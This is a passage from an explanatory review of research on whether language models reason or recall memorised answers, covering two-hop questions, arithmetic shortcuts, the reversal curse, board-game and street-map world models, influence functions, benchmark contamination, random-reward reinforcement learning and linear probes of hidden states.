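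With this change, the model answered nearly all the questions in both groups. Early in training, it had memorised its two-hop training examples and could answer them after a single pass. This ability collapsed just as its accuracy on new questions jumped, so it had moved from retrieving memorised answers to working in two steps. On a version of the task in simple English, it scored about 95% on the group without two-hop examples, where an ordinary looped model mostly failed.

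The benefit was much smaller in ordinary language modelling. Fu and colleagues trained models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard tests, against 49.3% for an ordinary looped model. They trained only one model of each design, so part of that difference could be due to chance.

### A shortcut in arithmetic

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, studied chains of sums, where the model cannot simply recall a fact. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on problems such as

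m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22, b = ?

The model had to give the answer without writing any steps. All the arithmetic used remainders after division by 23, which kept the numbers small.

When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the model learned to work through them one at a time. It solved every test problem with up to five steps, the longest in its training data, as well as 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. Activation patching showed intermediate results moving from one step to the next as they passed up through the layers. Accuracy collapsed when the experimenters stopped each token from drawing on anything before its own step, but it recovered quickly once tokens could also draw on the previous step.

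A model trained on the same kind of problems with the equations shuffled solved only about 40% of five-step problems. It did no better when the test equations were in order, so it had not learned the stepwise method. It had learned to add up the numbers with their signs. In the problem above, this gives 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is correct. If the second equation is instead z = 11 − m, the correct answer is still 22 (m is 11, so z is 0), but the shortcut gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44. The shortcut fails because subtracting m should reverse the signs of the numbers that make up m.

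The errors fit this explanation. On five-step problems with the equations in order, the model scored 92% when no variable was subtracted, 20% when one was, and 3 to 5% when two or more were. A random guess would be right about 4% of the time. In the data, each step after the first has a 25% chance of subtracting a variable, so the shortcut works on 0.75⁴ ≈ 32% of five-step problems. Adding lucky guesses on the rest gives an expected score of about 35%, close to the 37 to 43% that the model achieved. The same calculation gives 58% for three-step problems, but the model scored 81 to 87%, so it was doing more than stringing numbers together on short problems.

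Lin and colleagues argue that more data does not fix the underlying flaw, but their results are less clear. They tested a larger, pretrained GPT-2 on the hardest five-step problems, in which every variable is subtracted. Accuracy rose from 5% to 25% when they doubled the number of problem templates, and to 47% when they then used ten times as many five-step templates. They report that the weakness persisted on six-step problems, which were longer than any in training. Increasing the model's size beyond about 350 million parameters brought no further gain. More data of the same kind clearly helped, although a smaller model had learned the method from far less data when the equations came in a fixed order.

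Larger language models of 2024 had the same weakness when they could not write out their steps. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when both variables were subtracted. The model did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables, so the number of steps can't explain the drop.

### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often cannot name Mary's husband, a failure called the reversal curse. The obvious explanation is that the training text states the fact in only one direction, though a model that had learned the general rule about husbands and wives would not need to see both.

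In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave transformers many examples from which to learn rules for reversing facts. In their main experiments, the training data stated facts in both directions for 50,000 invented entities and in only one direction for another 30,000. The models then had to supply the missing direction.

When each entity was a single symbol, the models scored about 0.95 on a measure that averages 1 for a correct first choice, ½ for a correct second choice and so on. The researchers then gave each entity a two-part name, like a first name and surname, with ten entities sharing each part. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, whatever the depth of the network. The rule and the facts were the same in both cases, so a transformer can learn to reverse a fact, but something about building entities from two-part names prevents it.

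Wang and Sun attribute the failure to the binding problem, a term from cognitive science for the difficulty of combining scattered information into one concept. One of the two causes they suggest is inconsistency. The network represents Mary Stone in its lower layers when her name appears in the input and in its upper layers when she is the answer, and nothing forces the two representations to match. It may therefore store the marriage as a fact about Tom without connecting it to Mary as a subject. This resembles the two-hop failure, in which the upper layers could not use what the lower layers had learned.

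The other is entanglement. People with similar names activate some of the same units in the network, so learning about one of them also changes the representation of the other. In a simplified layer, one training step changes the representation a of one person by

Δa = −η[(α·α)gₐ + (α·β)g_b]

where gₐ and g_b are the gradients (a correction moves each person's representation against its gradient), α and β list how strongly each name activates the units, and η is the size of the step. The second term is interference from the other person. It disappears only if the overlap α·β is zero.

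To test the first cause, the researchers had the model predict its own internal representation of the answer instead of the answer's name. The two representations of each entity then matched, and the model began to reverse facts. The model did worse in deeper networks and when more entities shared a name, as the entanglement account predicts. Adding a memory layer that effectively gave each name its own slot greatly improved the results. A wider network with about as many parameters improved them only slightly, so lack of capacity was not the main obstacle. The memory layer did not help an ordinary transformer, which still had inconsistent representations.

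These fixes support the binding explanation for invented names. They are not yet general, because the experimenters had to specify where in the network the concepts form, and the memory layer relies on each name referring to exactly one entity. Wang and Sun present binding as a conjecture about large language models.

### Othello boards and street maps

The moves in a board game determine the state of the board, so a model trained on lists of moves might learn to represent the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested this with Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. In this game, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flipping their opponent's discs, so a single move can change many squares. The model received only the moves, not the state of the board.

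The researchers could nevertheless read the contents of each square from the hidden states. When they altered the hidden states to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, this shows that the board representation plays a causal role in the predictions. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move, and that adding simple vectors to the hidden states controls its behaviour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, so the finding is probably not specific to one architecture.

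In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) got a less favourable result with transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection. One model, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest path between new pairs of intersections 97% of the time.

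However, legal moves are weak evidence of a map. The researchers illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

A better test compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The model trained on shortest routes scored 10% on this test, and one trained on 91 million random walks through Manhattan scored 50%. A map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained impossible streets that crossed over others. A map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors can't explain the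 false streets.

The incoherence hurt the shortest-route model when it had to take detours. Replacing 1% of its turns with other legal turns cut its success rate from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk model still succeeded 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on artificially generated games and the other on championship games. The first treated different openings that led to the same board as equivalent, and it still made legal moves when its chosen moves were replaced with others. The second did poorly on both tests, although the two models had looked similar in the earlier ones. The Othello and Manhattan results therefore conflict less than they first seem to. Strong players and efficient drivers encounter a narrow range of situations, so a model trained on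 their games or routes can predict well without representing the complete board or map. Predicting well without one is harder when the training examples are more varied, even if they are aimless.

The network's shape may also matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model with 48 narrow layers on the taxi routes. It had about as many parameters as the 12-layer model trained on shortest routes. Adding layers improved performance substantially, but widening them hardly helped. Depth can't be the only factor, though, because the random-walk model already had 48 layers.

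### Orbits without gravity

A street map says where things are. A law of force also says why they move, so it is a causal model of the world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems and found that it predicted new orbits accurately. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to give the force on each planet. According to Newton, the force between a sun of mass M and a planet of mass m at distance r is

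F = GMm/r²

where G is a constant. A model that had already worked out this law should need few examples to apply it. Instead, the forces it predicted were poor, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense. The formula also changed with the set of solar systems that the researchers used.

They used a similar test for Othello. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned a model on a few labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that ended in the same position. The models tended instead to group boards by their legal next moves. This is consistent with the earlier interventions, because a model can use a representation of the board to choose its moves and still rely on something simpler when it learns a new task.

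The orbit result shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee a causal model. The transformer still succeeded at its original task, since its training rewarded only correct positions. The astronomer Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits, using ellipses, decades before Newton explained them. The fine-tuning test could also miss a law that the model represents in a form that a few examples don't reveal. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that gravitational force did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and looks for the reason in the model's inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make some solutions easier to learn than others.

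### From small models to frontier models

In these experiments, more data of the same kind, or more parameters, did not always remove a reasoning failure. Larger models and models trained on larger datasets still failed two-hop questions with isolated facts, but a looped design solved most of them. Where the data made the difference, its variety or form was often what mattered, as with the artificial Othello games and the ordered equations.

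Frontier models may not have the same faults. Web text mentions well-known facts in many contexts, so they are rarely isolated as they were in the experiments, though obscure facts may be. Natural facts could have appeared both alone and in combination during pretraining, which may be why larger language models could combine them with invented facts in the 2024 experiments on two-hop latent reasoning. However, GPT-4 resembled the taxi models in one respect. In the 2024 tests by Vafa and colleagues, it solved every fully specified seating puzzle but scored only 21% when it had to treat different descriptions of the same situation alike.

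Those models are two or more years old, and nearly all the small-model experiments exclude written reasoning. A current reasoning model can write down the bridge entity and then recall the isolated fact on its own. It could therefore answer a two-hop question correctly even if its upper layers still have the fault that Zhang and colleagues found.

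## Tracing answers back to training text

Large language models learn from trillions of tokens of real text, so researchers have to trace an answer's origins after training. They can test the memorised-retrieval explanation this way. If a model answers by recalling stored text, it should do better on problems whose terms are common in its training data and worse on problems written after its training ended. Documents containing the answer should also strongly influence its output.

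### Common and rare terms

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested the first prediction on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. They counted how often each number appears in that text, then asked the model questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 36% of the multiplication questions correctly. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth. For addition, where it scored 88% overall, the difference was 17 points.

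Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the text, so a model that had learned to multiply should have multiplied them correctly. The effect of frequency vanished on one task, converting decades to years. With eight examples, GPT-J got nearly every conversion right, however common the number. That task only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, a rule that works for every number.

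Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Common numbers such as 10, 20 and 50 are also easier to multiply, which could account for part of the difference. *Pythia* (2023) tracked the same effect during training in models of several sizes. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did badly at arithmetic even late in training, however common the numbers were, so frequent exposure was not enough by itself.

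A causal test has to change the training text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The models first chose whichever name they had seen more often, then chose by position in the question, and finally by size. They never got beyond choosing by position when examples of the task made up 0.01% of the training text, but they learned to compare sizes at 0.1%. Mentioning every country about equally often greatly weakened the early preference for common names and led the models to compare sizes earlier. OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, went through the same stages in the same order, although it skipped a stage on some tasks.

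This frequency effect comes from a shortcut rather than from recalling a memorised answer. OLMo-2's training text mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, but few documents can have stated that France is larger. Choosing the more frequent name often works because writers tend to mention large countries more. When accuracy rises with frequency, the cause may therefore be a shortcut, a better representation of common terms or a stored answer, and the correlation alone cannot show which.

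### Probable and improbable answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) looked at how common the answer is instead of the question. It argues that training to predict the next word should leave models with a preference for probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. Decoding a shift cipher, for example, means moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, whatever the message says. Language models of the time nevertheless did much better on such tasks when the correct output was a probable sentence. Some test sentences had one word changed, so the correct output was an improbable sentence such as "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?"

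A model can write "own" at the end of that sentence without having memorised the sentence. Suppose the coded letters make "owl" 20 times as likely as "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as likely to end such a sentence. By Bayes' rule, "own" is then 50 times as likely as "owl" overall. A person reading bad handwriting reasons similarly and is usually right. The preference for probable answers therefore shows that expectations about text affect the result, but not that the model retrieved a stored sentence.

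The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still rose from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. How common a task was affected accuracy less than in the earlier study. The model formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or second letters of words, but used far more tokens for second letters. But when sorting harder lists, in which every word began with "i", it was more accurate in alphabetical order than in reverse order.

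That model is now two years old. Frequency still affects factual recall in newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which do better on popular subjects than on obscure ones. We can't infer from this whether the best models of late 2026 still decode improbable sentences less accurately.

Frequency also seems to matter more for facts than for reasoning. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compared the probabilities models assigned to their outputs with how often related phrases occurred together in the training text. The link was strongest for factual questions, and it grew with model size only for those questions. On reasoning and translation, larger models produced more novel text.

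### Which documents influenced an answer

The most direct way to measure a document's effect would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. Since that is far too expensive for a large model, researchers estimate the result with an influence function:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the log-probability of the answer, and L for the loss, which is high when the model predicts the document badly. ∇L determines the direction in which training on the document moves the parameters. H⁻¹ adjusts that movement for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters, and ∇f converts the result into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive score means that giving the document slightly more weight in training would have made the answer more likely.

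The Hessian H has one entry for every pair of parameters, so researchers can only approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) did so for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the influential texts had a more abstract connection to the answer. Influence fell almost to zero when a text stated the key phrases in the opposite order, which fits the reversal curse.

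*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses the method to compare reasoning with factual recall. The researchers studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million documents from their pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points or solving a simple equation.

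The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to factual questions 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, compared with 7% and 0% for mathematical questions. Missing data does not fully explain the low figures for mathematics. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents that contained results of individual steps, but those documents did not rank among the 500.

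The influential documents for mathematics often showed a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap, and neither did control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. Each document also had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one, relative to the amount of information in the answer. One would expect this if the models had learned a general method from many examples of its use.

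One result fits that account less well. In the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence on mathematics questions than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suspect noise, because the top document for the most extreme question was unrelated to it. They also sampled only a small part of the pretraining data, so they could have missed rare documents with a strong influence. They chose types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so the study explains successes on simple mathematics better than it explains failures.

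Influence functions may be unreliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because of approximation errors and partly because a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. But Ruis and colleagues checked their method by retraining, and found that removing highly ranked documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data lowered its accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The broad patterns across millions of scores are therefore more trustworthy than the rank of any one document.

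*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence for the distinction between methods and facts. In its experiments, models trained first on abstract, rule-governed data learned better from the ordinary text, code or mathematics that followed. The abstract data contained no facts about the world, so the benefit must have come from something more general than facts.

### Published problems and fresh ones

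Test problems often end up in training data along with their solutions, which researchers call contamination. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected contamination in the Alice in Wonderland puzzle. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for it by showing models only the first 60% of a problem, because a model that has not seen the problem can rarely guess how it ends.

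| Model | Test | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 (older) | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 (older) | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 1% |

A Qwen model given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" correctly supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and none of the 30 from 2025. Both sets come from the same contest, which suggests that a difference in style doesn't explain the drop.

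### Rewards that ignore the answer

Contamination became central to a dispute about reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama 3 and OLMo-2 often gained nothing from random rewards.

Shao and colleagues argue that the training strengthened Qwen's existing and useful tendency to write out its reasoning as code without running it. The share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%. They attribute this to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise only to 60%, but a token at 85% has a ceiling of 102%, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never restricts its rise. Clipping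 could therefore favour whatever the model was already likely to write.

Wu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the training helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised. They generated new arithmetic problems whose answers could not have leaked, and trained Qwen on those. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random ones gave no reliable gain. Much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 also came from comparing against a low baseline. Before this training, Qwen scored considerably higher without the standard chat format than with it, and training mostly brought it up to that higher score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several papers of this kind, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples.

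*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found further signs of retrieval in Qwen2.5 and the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo. Accuracy rose slightly on the fresh LiveMathBench problems, and the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They probably came from better-organised answers, since there was no leaked solution to recall.

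*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that contamination does not fully explain the gains from random rewards. It reports that random rewards also improved a version of Llama trained on another model's reasoning, and that Qwen improved even with clipping turned off. The Llama result is weak evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues describe both the base model and the teacher model as contaminated on MATH-500. A smaller Qwen model that may also have been contaminated gained less, which suggests that leaked answers alone are not enough. Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit more because most of their answers are already right, so a random reward less often reinforces a mistake.

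The stronger reply is *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used newly generated word problems. Mao and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training it on more task-focused text. Both learned from the same sets of answers with the same random rewards. The later version started at 13.5% and reached 80% in its best run, while the earlier one started at 2.5% and never ended above 14%.

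The best run exaggerates the effect, because choosing it requires knowing the right answers. The later version's average gain was only 4.5 or 13.7 points, depending on which set of answers it learned from. Even so, the model cannot have recalled solutions to problems that did not exist during its training. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The training contained no mathematics problems, so the model had evidently learned how to go about answering.

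Leaked answers probably explain much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500, and the gains on new problems come from using existing skills. Both the answers and the skills came from earlier training, so a higher score after reinforcement learning is not by itself evidence of a new ability.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

Retrieval can also fail when the needed text is in the training data. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Research and the Technion, distinguished facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but could not access. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

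A model counted as having stored a fact if, given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, the model could supply the fact or answer a question placed at the end of the passage. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to answer four questions without the passage. For the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, two differently worded questions were about where Oasis first played, and two were about which band first played at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they had to answer immediately. With a chain of thought, they failed to recall 11–12%.

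In models trained for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. Thinking recovered at most 20% of the facts that models had not stored. None of the questions required combining facts, so the extra text probably helped the models recall facts already in their parameters.

Recall failed most often for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular. It directly recalled 85% of the stored facts from the most popular pages, but only 63% of those from the least popular. Reversed questions were also harder, except when the model could choose from a list of answers. The reversal curse in these models may therefore be partly a problem of recall. Wang and Sun's small transformers, by contrast, had not connected the two directions.

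The definitions widen the apparent gap between storage and recall, because one success out of two counts as storage while knowledge requires four out of four. A long passage may also help a model infer a fact it has not stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. But these problems can't easily explain why thinking helped so much more with stored facts. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in OLMo 2, whose training text is searchable. Signals inside the models distinguished right from wrong answers about rare facts much better than the models' own choices did, and this gap was smaller in larger models.

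Repeating the same facts in the training data would not fix much of this, because the strongest models have already stored nearly all of them. Larger models do not necessarily recall stored facts better either. Between the 1-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%, but failures to recall stored facts became more common. Data that presents a fact in more ways might still help, as practice in two-hop questions helped the small models. Recall failures can also cause reasoning failures. A model that can name a singer's mother if it reasons first may fail to recall her name in the middle of a two-hop question.

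### Answers, methods and new problems

A model asked for the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) could recall the answer, 3, from a textbook page that uses the same points. It could instead recall the method, which is to divide the difference in height by the difference in width, and apply it: (8 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 3. Only the method works for new points, and a model can fail either to recall it or to apply it. In the hidden-rule task, Koplow and colleagues' models had a working program and still could not carry it out by hand.

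*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, defines memorisation roughly as learning that involves little generalisation, and acknowledges that there is no clear line between the two. Models memorise formulas too, so showing that an answer depends on training text does little to establish whether the model reasoned. That depends on whether it recalled the result, as the Qwen models did when they finished truncated problems, or a method that it then had to adapt, as the Command R models seem to have done on slopes.

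The mathematical proofs of 2026 are the clearest evidence that models do not simply recall answers, because nobody had solved these problems before. In October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. An internal Claude model found the central algorithm without human input. Many published results had assumed the hypothesis, so a model that repeated the literature would more likely have defended it than refuted it.

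Recalled methods may still have contributed a great deal to such proofs. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) accepts OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. It also says that the proof does not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on. Outsiders cannot use influence functions to measure how much recalled methods contributed, because they have neither the model nor its training data.

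The proofs also don't mean that the same models reason reliably. One unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 open problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). It attempted about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. That rate is extraordinary for open problems, but a model that achieves it can still answer a familiar test question from memory.

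## What can be read from hidden states

Anyone can record the hidden states of an open model such as Qwen, Llama or Pythia while it answers a question. If the model is asked who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is and answers wrongly, its hidden states may show whether it had identified Stevie Wonder. This would help distinguish a missing representation from a readout failure.

### Linear probes and the logit lens

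The usual tool is a linear probe. An experimenter runs the model on many prompts, records a hidden state h for each, and labels it with the feature of interest, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The probe learns a weight for every number in the hidden state and estimates the probability that the subject is plural:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h is the sum of the numbers in the hidden state, each multiplied by its weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum of w·h and b into a probability. The language model's own parameters do not change. The probe's weights also define a direction, and adding a positive multiple of w to the hidden state raises the probability the probe assigns to the subject being plural.

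The logit lens needs no training. A language model scores each token v in its vocabulary by multiplying the last hidden state by a list of weights for that token:

score of token v = h·w_v

The logit lens applies the same calculation to a hidden state from an earlier layer. It shows which token the model would output if its remaining layers did nothing.

A probe and the model's output can give different results for the same hidden state h. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model assigns "are" a higher probability than "is" only if h·(w_are − w_is) is positive, where w_are and w_is are the output weights for the two words. The model's choice therefore depends on one fixed direction, while a probe can learn whichever direction best separates singular from plural.

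He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found such a disagreement in Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints (copies saved during training). After 512 of the 143,000 training steps, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the model itself chose between the verb forms no better than chance. The gap narrowed later in training. In small models that the researchers trained themselves, a similar gap closed sooner when the model learned its output weights faster, so slow learning of those weights was part of the cause.

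### What to compare a probe with

A probe's high score means little without a comparison. A hidden state in Qwen3-14B has 5,120 numbers, and a linear rule with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples. Experimenters therefore test each probe on examples it was not trained on. They also train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels, which shows how well the same method scores when the labels are unrelated to the hidden states.

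Another baseline is to always guess the majority class. If a model answers 63% of questions correctly, a probe that always predicts "correct" is right 63% of the time without using the hidden states. The prompts also need to have the same format across classes. If all the plural sentences were longer than the singular ones, a probe could score well by detecting length.

A probe that passes these tests shows that a simple rule can extract the information from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Hidden states contain a lot of information that has no bearing on the answer, such as the prompt's language or length.

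A poor probe result doesn't prove that a hidden state is irrelevant to a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could barely read the count from some hidden states in the middle layers, but replacing those states changed the models' answers.

### Causal questions that models answer wrongly

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) looked for readout failures in questions about cause and effect. They used 80 questions whose prompts contradict common sense, for example by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models had to answer yes or no according to the prompt.

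At least 96.9% of the time, the probe gave the answer that the prompt supported, even though the researchers trained it only on questions that agree with common sense. The models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters all had this gap, so increasing model size did not close it.

Several comparisons support the result. "Yes" was correct for 47.5% of the questions, so a constant answer would have scored about 50%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 points lower than the real ones, at roughly 61 to 70%, which is a fairer baseline than 50%. The logit lens scored only 50 to 58% at the layers where the probe did well, so the information was not yet in the form of an answer.

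The format of the question also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26% when asked whether one thing caused another, 71% when it had to choose between two arrows and 99% when the arrows were labelled as options A and B. Ding and Zhang conclude that the model encodes the answer but fails to output it as an ordinary yes or no. However, the multiple-choice version may be easier, because choosing between "smoking → cancer" and "cancer → smoking" does not require working out whether smoking causes or prevents cancer.

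The probe has a similar weakness. It was trained on pairs of questions, one on whether A causes B and the other on whether B causes A, so it could have learned something about the wording. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the question's format, and that a probe trained on one wording transfers poorly to others, with an average accuracy of 67%. They therefore rely on a stricter set of questions, some about direct causes and others about common causes or mere correlations. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's stated answers were both right on all of these, so the results support the probe but don't reproduce the gap between the two.

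Some evidence suggests that the model used the information the probe read. Removing the probe's direction from Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states eliminated 96% of the difference between its responses to paired questions, far more than removing a random direction. But pushing the hidden state along that direction did not reliably change a yes to a no. Replacing the whole hidden state with the one from a matched common-sense question (activation patching) corrected 57% of the wrong answers.

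Even a real gap between probe accuracy and output accuracy does not show where the information was lost. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B a score of −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. The model always outputs A, and a probe of the hidden state could be right on all of its errors. But B's score also reveals the correct answer, so the information reached the output scores and the error arose only when the model compared them.

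In one test, Pythia-1.4B was given prompts that assign a task to each of six names and then ask for one of the tasks. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, a decoder trained on its last hidden state found the right task 14% of the time, compared with 18% for a decoder trained on the model's scores for the possible answers. There was no sign that the hidden state held more information than the scores, although both decoders had only 20 training examples per answer.

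### Reasoning types that turned out to be formats

Format was a partial confound in *Causal Tongue-Tie* and a complete one in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The latter gave 750 questions to Qwen3-14B from three tests that supposedly call for different types of reasoning: LogiQA for deduction, ARC-Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) for induction, and αNLI, which asks for the most likely explanation of two events, for abduction. A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning 100% of the time.

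Each type came from its own test, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising the test. The tests' questions differed in vocabulary and subject, and αNLI offered two options instead of four. When Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove the effects of source, number of options and response length from the hidden states, the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing.

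Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had three entirely separate ways of reasoning. The source and the type of reasoning were the same label, so removing everything that predicts the source also removes everything that predicts the type. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length.

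The experiment therefore shows that the original 100% is not evidence for types of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model reasons in one uniform way. The other evidence for uniformity is weak. The paper compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type, and the closest match was the intended type 42.5% of the time, which is above chance. Matching hidden states to a short description is also a crude way to classify reasoning. A better test would use questions with the same layout, vocabulary and number of options for all three types of reasoning.

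### Similar hidden states, different answers

Researchers usually probe one model at a time. They have also compared hidden states across models, partly to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models trained in different ways converge on a shared representation of reality. If that were true, and the shared representation drove the models' answers, their hidden states should be most similar on the problems they solve.

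Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found the opposite on most of their problems. They studied 16 models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 800 problems split equally among grade-school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday common sense. The main comparison covered all 91 pairs of 14 models, and the two largest models served as a check.

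They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y hold two models' hidden states, with one row per problem and each column's average subtracted, then
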